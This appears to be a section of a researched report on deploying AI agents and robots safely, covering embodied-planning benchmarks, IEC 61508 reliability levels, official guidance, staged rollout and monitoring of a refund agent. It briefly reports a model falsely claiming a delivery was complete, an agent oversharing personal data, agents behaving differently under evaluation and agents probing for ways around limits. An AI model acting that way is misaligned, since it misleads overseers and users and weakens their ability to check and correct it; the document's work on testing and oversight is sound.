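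When something goes wrong, a machine should end up in what engineers call a safe state, and cutting the power doesn't always put it there. A closed inlet valve is a safe state for the water tank, but closing the cooling-water valve on a hot chemical reactor could cause an explosion. Rausand notes that a machine may have to pass through several intermediate states to reach its final one, and that some equipment is safe only while something continuously controls it. An aircraft's flight controls, for instance, can't switch off in mid-air. The designer has to choose the safe state in advance, because a model that has just failed shouldn't be relied on to choose it.

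A safety system must also avoid stopping the machine unnecessarily. If the warehouse scanner halts the arm every time a trolley passes, employees will be tempted to cover the scanner.

Some faults in a safety system stay hidden until the system has to act. While a robot arm is moving normally, a seized brake looks the same as a working one. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, explains that the probability of such a hidden failure grows over time. HSE therefore expects companies to carry out proof tests, which check whether the safety system still works.

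### Experiments with robots and household tasks

Sharrock and colleagues wanted to measure the planner alone, so they used a simple wheeled robot with no arm. Its task was to deliver butter to someone in the building. They divided this into five smaller tasks, added the complete delivery as a sixth, and ran each task five times with six models. Three people operated the same robot through a web interface for comparison. The table shows the success rates of the three best models.

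| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Identify the bag that contains butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user confirms taking the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in steps of at most four metres | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
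| Complete the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

A single run changes a model's score on a task by 20 percentage points, and the top two models differ by only one success in 30 runs. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Training a model specifically for robots didn't help here. Google's robot-adapted model, Gemini ER 1.5, averaged 27%.

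Some failures were not dangerous. In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 suspected the right bag, turned the robot to get a better view, lost track of where it was and gave up. Sharrock and colleagues scored this as a failure but note that no answer is often better than an overconfident one. Grok 4 made a more worrying mistake when it reported that the butter had been delivered and sent the robot back to its dock six seconds later, before anyone could have confirmed taking the butter.

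The robot also drove down stairs during testing. Telling the model that the robot had wheels made it avoid stairs, but Sharrock and colleagues point out that nobody could list every such limitation for a more complex machine. Even after being told about the wheels, the model once moved the robot closer to some stairs to photograph them as a warning, misjudged the distance and drove it over the edge. A downward-facing sensor connected to the brakes could have prevented this without any instruction to the model.

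A much larger test suggests that better planning does not by itself make plans safe. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) presents DESPITE, a set of 12,279 planning tasks involving physical dangers and violations of norms. Ordinary code checked the plans of 23 models. The best planner failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4% of the tasks, but produced dangerous plans for 28.3%. The tasks were about dangers, so this is not the rate to expect in ordinary housework. But the result shows that a developer can't judge a robot's safety by how often it completes its tasks.

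A model may recognise a hazard when asked about it but ignore it while doing another task, so a developer who tests only with questions would miss this failure. *SafetyALFRED* (2026) tests both abilities on the same kinds of household hazard, such as fires, falls and spoiled food. In one part the model answers questions about the hazards, and in the other it has to complete a chore and deal with any hazard it meets.

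A second model can check the plan. *EMBGuard* (2026) reports a "safe precision" of 92.1% for its guard model with four billion parameters. By the usual definition, this means about 8% of the actions the guard accepted as safe were unsafe. The guard correctly identified hazards in only 23.4% of cases, and a version half its size did so in 6.6%. Such a guard could be a useful extra check on plans, but it can't replace the independent safety system.

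Developers can also use these benchmarks to decide what to guard against. *CAPSafe* (2026) links each cause of a household hazard to the robot action that could trigger it and rates its severity. A developer could add an interlock for each of the most severe combinations.

All of these are laboratory results, including the robot's falls down the stairs, which happened during the researchers' own tests. They show mistakes that models can make, but not how often robots in homes and factories injure people or damage property. The accidents described in earlier sections don't show this either, because none of them involved a robot or an industrial machine.

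### Official guidance for industrial equipment

Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as dams, power stations and water treatment plants. The main official advice on using AI in these systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it on 3 December 2025 with eight partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

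The guidance states that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology, because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone and can invent plausible but false information.

CISA still expects industrial companies to use language models, but mostly in business systems, possibly with data exported from the plant. Simpler predictive models would work closer to the machines. A language model could therefore summarise a pump's maintenance history, but it should not decide whether a pressure reading calls for an emergency shutdown.

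The guidance also contains practical advice for any AI system connected to a plant:

- **Access:** The plant should send data out to the AI system, so that the AI system needs no permanent connection into the plant's network.
- **Control:** Operators should limit how far AI can actively control equipment without a person involved.
- **Fallback:** If the AI system's output falls below set limits for performance or safety, the plant should return to conventional automation or manual control.
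- **Testing:** A new system should start on test equipment, move on to more realistic setups that include real hardware, and reach the live plant only after that.

Keeping a person involved protects less than it might seem to. CISA warns that operators may rely too heavily on AI, lose the skills to run equipment by hand, and notice a problem only after it has grown. It suggests training operators to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound of the machine.

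CISA gives the example of a fictional system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. It lists one risk, that someone might replace equipment too early. Predicting failures this way is a good first use for AI because a wrong prediction costs money but leaves time to correct the mistake.

The guidance is voluntary. It acknowledges that current international technical standards for AI mostly concern office computing and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure.

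### How reliable a safety function has to be

IEC 61508 shows how large the gap is. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for safety functions, such as stopping the arm when a person comes too close. A demand is an occasion when the function has to act. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* reproduces the limits for each level from the standard's 2010 edition. The last two columns, from guidance in the 2000 edition, show how much failure-free testing or use would support the strictest rate in each level with 95% confidence.

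| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour, in continuous use | Failure-free demands needed | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 300 | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 3,000 | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 30,000 | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 300,000 | 3 billion |

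Under the standard, nobody may claim a failure rate below one in 100,000 demands. Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 requirement as below 10^-5, but in the standard's table 10^-5 is the lower end of the SIL 4 range.

The best agent in Princeton University's tracker fails 20% of its tasks, and the best model in Butter-Bench failed 60%. These rates aren't directly comparable with safety integrity levels (SILs), which limit only dangerous failures of a safety function, because most failed tasks are harmless. The 28.3% rate of dangerous plans in DESPITE is a closer match, since that test also measured whether plans avoided danger. The lowest level, SIL 1, requires a dangerous failure rate below 10%.

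The model's error rate matters even with a good safety system. A system that fails to stop one dangerous movement in 1,000 will let one through about every 1,000 years if the model makes one a year, but about every 2.7 years if the model makes one a day.

### Why one failure in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials

The 3/n rule for test runs of an agent also applies to safety functions. To show with 95% confidence that a function fails no more than once in 10,000 demands, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. At two minutes per trial, that takes about 42 days of nonstop testing. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 47,000 trials in total, without a second failure.

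The per-hour limits are even harder to support. To support the strictest SIL 3 rate, 1,000 identical robots would have to run day and night for 34 years without a dangerous failure.

IEC also allows this calculation only if the tests have the same mix of situations as real use, the tests are independent of each other, and the tester can detect every failure. A company can count past use at several sites only if they all ran the identical version of the software under similar conditions. The count therefore restarts at zero when a provider replaces the model behind a robot.

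Simulations could supply 30,000 trials quickly, but they may not meet the first condition. Sharrock and colleagues used a real robot because simulations don't reliably reproduce the messiness of the physical world. A simulated warehouse may have no dirty lenses or half-open boxes.

A simple safety function is much easier to test than a language model that plans for a robot. IEC gives the example of a shutdown that depends on two measurements, such as temperature and pressure. Checking that it switches at the right values, to within 1% of each measurement's range, takes about 100 × 100, or 10,000, evenly spread tests. With three measurements it takes a million, and with ten, 10^20. The language model's input can be thousands of tokens of text plus a stream of camera images.

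## Deciding whether to deploy, and what to watch afterwards

The online shop's refund agent only has to save more money than its mistakes cost. It doesn't have to meet the limits for a machine's safety function. The shop can estimate both the savings and the cost of mistakes from a test. Those estimates stay valid only while the agent and its customers resemble those in the test, so the shop should release the agent gradually and keep measuring both.

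### What 1,500 test refunds can settle

Suppose the shop tests the agent on 1,500 different requests and it gets 30 refunds wrong, an error rate of 2%. Another 1,500 requests would probably give a slightly different rate. The 95% confidence interval for the true error rate is about 1.4% to 2.8%.

As before, a correct refund saves $5 and a wrong one costs $200. By the action threshold from the section on confidence, the agent breaks even at an error rate of 5/205, or 2.4%. That is inside the interval, so the test doesn't show whether the agent would save or lose money. If the error rate stayed at 2%, the shop would need about 4,700 test refunds to bring the top of the interval below 2.4%.

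Limiting the loss is quicker than extending the test. If a cap limits the cost of a wrong refund to $50, the break-even error rate rises to 5/55, or 9.1%, well above the top of the interval. The table assumes that one refund in five exceeds the cap and goes to a clerk, which leaves the agent with 800 refunds a day.

| True error rate | Daily result without a cap | Daily result with losses limited to $50 |
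|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | gain of $2,130 | gain of $3,380 |
| 2.0% | gain of $900 | gain of $3,120 |
| 2.8% | loss of $740 | gain of $2,770 |

At a 2% error rate, the cap reduces the expected loss on wrong refunds from $4,000 to $800 a day. The $3,200 saved is more than the $1,000 a day that the shop spends on clerks' time for the larger refunds.

These figures are somewhat optimistic. A $50 cap on payments doesn't limit the cost of sorting out a mistake. If that takes $30 of a clerk's time, a wrong refund can cost $80, and the break-even rate is 5.9%. The error rate may also be different for cheap orders, so the shop should recount the test errors using only refunds of up to $50. The cap also doesn't stop the agent from wrongly refusing a customer, who may never shop there again.

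Princeton University recommends that organizations set minimum reliability scores that an agent must reach before it moves from testing to live use, with higher minimums for agents that handle money. It leaves each organization to choose the numbers, and calculating a break-even rate is one way to do that.

### Rare large losses

Even if the average loss is $200, a single loss could be large enough to bankrupt the shop. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 wrong refunds cost $100, and the other, on a wholesale order, costs $100,100. The average is still $200, but a test with 30 wrong refunds has a 97% chance of including no wholesale order. The shop would then estimate the average loss at $100 and the break-even rate at 4.8%, and wrongly conclude that the agent was clearly profitable. At 20 wrong refunds a day, the $100,100 mistake would happen about once every 50 days.

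The shop should therefore work out both the average and the worst possible loss for each action, and set caps that rule out losses it can't afford. More testing is a poor substitute, because a test would need tens of thousands of refunds to include the rare mistake.

Combined safety scores can also hide differences in how much harm agents do when they break rules. In Princeton University's tracker, two agents score 0.98 and 0.97 for following rules. Their severity scores are much further apart, at 0.75 and 0.44 (higher is milder), yet their combined safety scores are 0.99 and 0.98.

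### Four stages of release

A staged release lets the shop find out where its test was wrong while few customers are affected. The numbers in this table are examples for the refund agent with its cap.

| Stage | Evidence needed to advance | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past requests | The whole confidence interval is below the break-even rate, and no possible error is unaffordable | |
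| Operation without effect, beside the clerks | The same result on live requests over at least two weeks | Errors of a kind that the past requests did not contain |
| 5% of live refunds, all checked by a clerk | The same result after 30 days, or 1,500 refunds | Five wrong refunds in a day, or any refund above the cap |
| Wider use, first 25% and then all refunds under the cap | Stable results at each step | An alarm that nobody can explain |

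Before replaying a past request to the agent, the shop must restore its records to their state before the clerk handled that request. Otherwise the agent could read the right answer in the order history. Realistic cases matter too. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, describes a trial in which an agent used a browser to fill in applications for social assistance. It often included personal details that the application didn't need. The logs showed that it sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything it had received.

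During **operation without effect**, the agent receives live requests, but the harness only records its calls and the clerks make the actual refunds. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, and using live requests helps with this. A second clerk should settle disagreements between the agent and the first clerk, since either can be wrong. This stage can't show how the agent handles what follows a refund, such as a timeout or an angry reply.

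Software should randomly pick the small share of live cases (5%) that the agent handles. If clerks choose which requests to hand over, they may pick the easy ones and make the agent look better than it is.

**Wider use.** The shop should keep enough trained clerks to take the work back. IMDA recommends giving employees enough training and practice to keep their basic skills.

Before each stage begins, the shop should write down what would make it go back, because managers who have already announced a launch may find excuses for bad results.

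Singapore's Government Technology Agency released its coding agents in this way, according to IMDA. From October 2025 it gave two of them only to its own employees, for use on less critical systems and without connections to outside tools. Meanwhile it built central logging and tested its safeguards. The next phase adds other agencies and then contractors. IMDA's account includes no failure rates, so it doesn't show how many accidents this method prevents.

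### What to record and watch

The most important evidence is what happened in the systems the agent changed. Each day the shop can compare the payment company's records with the harness's log and the agent's reports. This would reveal a double refund, or a refund that the agent reported but never made. The Australian Signals Directorate likewise recommends independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs.

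It would not reveal the error in the desk chair refund, which matches in all three records. To find such errors, someone has to compare a random sample of refunds with the customers' messages. Complaints help too, but they arrive late and miss most overpayments.

| What to watch | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Payments compared with the log | Double, missing or unlogged refunds | Refunds for the wrong item |
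| A random sample read by a clerk | Wrong items and misread messages | Very rare errors |
| Calls per hour and per request | An agent stuck in a loop | Errors at the normal pace |
| Repeated failures and rejected calls | A broken tool, or an agent looking for a way around a limit | Wrong calls that succeed |
| Cost per request and in total | Loops, and changes in how long the model reasons | Errors that use no extra computation |

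Watching the total cost would also have exposed the unnecessary $375-a-month database, described in the section on causes, well before six months had passed.

For each refund, the log should contain everything an investigator would need to rerun the session (see the section on causes). Such logs quickly become too long for anyone to read, so IMDA suggests prioritizing risky actions such as payments and database changes. The agent should not be able to edit the log, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends requiring a person to approve any request to delete log records.

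Failures may become predictable from changes in an agent's behaviour, such as less regular choices of action or more tool calls than usual. Princeton University lists this as a research question, so the shop shouldn't rely on it yet.

### Automatic cut-offs and false alarms

An automatic cut-off stops the agent or reduces its permissions when a measurement crosses a threshold. It has to run outside the model. Cyber Sierra, a company featured in IMDA's framework, uses one in an agent that fills in security questionnaires. If an answer still fails the automatic checks after three attempts, the software ends the run.

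Every threshold also produces some false alarms. For example, the refund limit in the section on permissions is 60 an hour. If the agent handles all 1,000 refunds a day and requests arrive at random but equally often at all hours, it will exceed that limit by chance about once every two weeks. Raising the limit to 70 reduces this to about once every five years and increases the maximum hourly payout only from $3,000 to $3,500. Real customers send more requests during the day, so the shop should base the limit on its own busiest hours.

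A cut-off based on errors is harder to choose. Suppose a clerk checks 50 random refunds a day, and the shop stops the agent if there are too many errors in one day's check.

| Errors that stop the agent | False alarms at the normal 2% | Average time to notice a rise to 4% | Average time to notice a rise to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | every 13 days | 3 days | 1.1 days |
| 5 or more | every 310 days | 20 days | 1.8 days |

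The better threshold depends on how much errors cost. Without a cap, the agent loses the shop $3,200 a day at a 4% error rate, so noticing the problem 17 days later would cost about $55,000. With losses capped at $50, the agent still saves money at 4%, and each day it is off after a false alarm costs the shop about $3,100 in savings. The shop should therefore stop the agent at three errors without the cap and at five with it.

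IMDA recommends reviewing minor alerts at a scheduled time and halting the agent for serious ones until a person has looked at them. For a moderate alert, the shop could lower the cap to $20. If the shop stops the agent, the harness should still record the results of refunds it has already sent, or the clerks who take over may pay them again.

### When the provider changes something

An agent can change even when its operator has changed nothing, because the model runs on someone else's servers and often inside someone else's harness. Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of such changes. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the company's servers, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes changes to its products in 2026.

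| Introduced | What changed | Days until Anthropic fixed or reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | Some requests went to servers set up for a longer context window | 30 |
| 25 August 2025 | Servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that didn't fit, such as Thai characters in English text | 8 |
| 25 or 26 August 2025 | Servers sometimes dropped the most probable token | 9 to 18, depending on the model |
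| 4 March 2026 | Claude Code's default reasoning effort went from high to medium | 34 |
| 26 March 2026 | A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour | 15 |
| 16 April 2026 | A new instruction limited the length of the model's text | 4 |

At first, only 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 were misrouted. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed its traffic made the fault worse, and two days later it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. Some customers were affected much more than others because follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server.

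The dropped tokens came from an attempted repair. In December 2024, Anthropic worked around a similar fault. In August 2025, it removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the cause, but the workaround had also been hiding a second bug. The same prompt could then succeed on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic was slow to notice these faults. Users began to complain in early August, but the company could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and only opened an investigation late in the month. Its tests did not detect the decline, partly because the model often recovered from single mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a log on its status page, it announced on 12 September that it had identified the causes. It published the full explanation five days later, six weeks after the first fault began.

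The 2026 changes had a similar history. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the changes affected different users at different times, which made the symptoms confusing. The reasoning bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. An affected agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps.

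The 2025 faults were in the servers, so pinning a dated snapshot of the model would not have prevented them. The 2026 changes affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API, so developers using the API with their own harness avoided them. Anthropic denies ever lowering quality on purpose to save capacity. Outsiders can't check this, but operators need to detect a drop in quality whatever its cause.

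### When to test again

These six cases suggest a rule for retesting:

- **Before any known change** to the model, prompt, tools, harness or settings, repeat the replay of past requests. For a new model, go through the later stages again too.
- **Every day**, run a fixed set of about 100 test refunds, with the payment tool replaced by a copy.
- **After an unexplained alarm or a change in the business**, such as a new range of products, repeat the full test with up-to-date requests.

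IMDA suggests a lighter review for small changes such as refined prompts. That is reasonable for the paperwork, but small changes should be tested as thoroughly as larger ones. The April 2026 instruction in Claude Code's system prompt asked for at most 25 words between tool calls. When Anthropic later tested the prompt line by line, it found a 3% drop on one test. It now runs a broad set of tests for every change to the prompt.

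The test is daily because of how long the faults lasted. A weekly test would have had a 43% chance of missing the four-day fault. Testing only before known changes isn't enough either, because no customer could have known about most of these changes in advance.

The daily test should use the same provider, settings and interface as the live agent, and run at different times of day. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and affected less than 0.0004% on Google's, so a test on either would probably have missed a fault that was common on Anthropic's own service. Even on Anthropic's service, a test of 100 single requests had a 45% chance of missing the fault when it affected 0.8% of requests. The daily test can detect large changes, but small ones may appear only in the clerk's samples over several weeks.

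An organization can also test a new model on replications of accidents, like those in ROGUE-AI. Wang and colleagues put the cost of testing a model on their replications at $0.54 to $47. If the new model fails a replication that the old one passed, that is a clear warning. A pass is weaker evidence, because a few sessions without harm prove little.

### Official advice and binding duties

Most of the current official guidance on agents is advice. CISA (2026) announced the guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate on 1 May 2026 as a joint publication with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its main recommendations are stricter than many companies' practice:

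- Use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and consider first whether a simpler process would do.
- Never give an agent broad or unrestricted access.
- Let the system's designers or operators, and not the agent, decide which actions need a person's approval.
- Increase access and autonomy in phases, and be ready to reduce them again.

The guidance doesn't give a numerical threshold for low risk. A $50 cap helps the refund agent qualify as low risk, but the agent also handles customers' personal data, so on a strict reading the shop shouldn't use it.

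Singapore's framework accepts a wider range of uses. The first version is dated 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA asks organizations to release agents gradually, monitor them, run each test several times, check an agent's steps as well as its final answer, and tell customers whom to contact if the agent malfunctions.

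The US standards agency NIST has asked for information about the security of agents. In its reply, Princeton University argued that NIST's existing frameworks deal with attackers but don't fully cover harm from unreliable agents. It suggested that NIST standardise repeated testing, and recommended an incident reporting system like aviation's.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act probably won't cover the refund agent, but ordinary law already does. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that following Singapore's framework is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Princeton University cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's answers. The ruling doesn't bind courts in other countries, but a shop should expect to be held responsible for its agent's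 refunds even if it has followed every recommendation.
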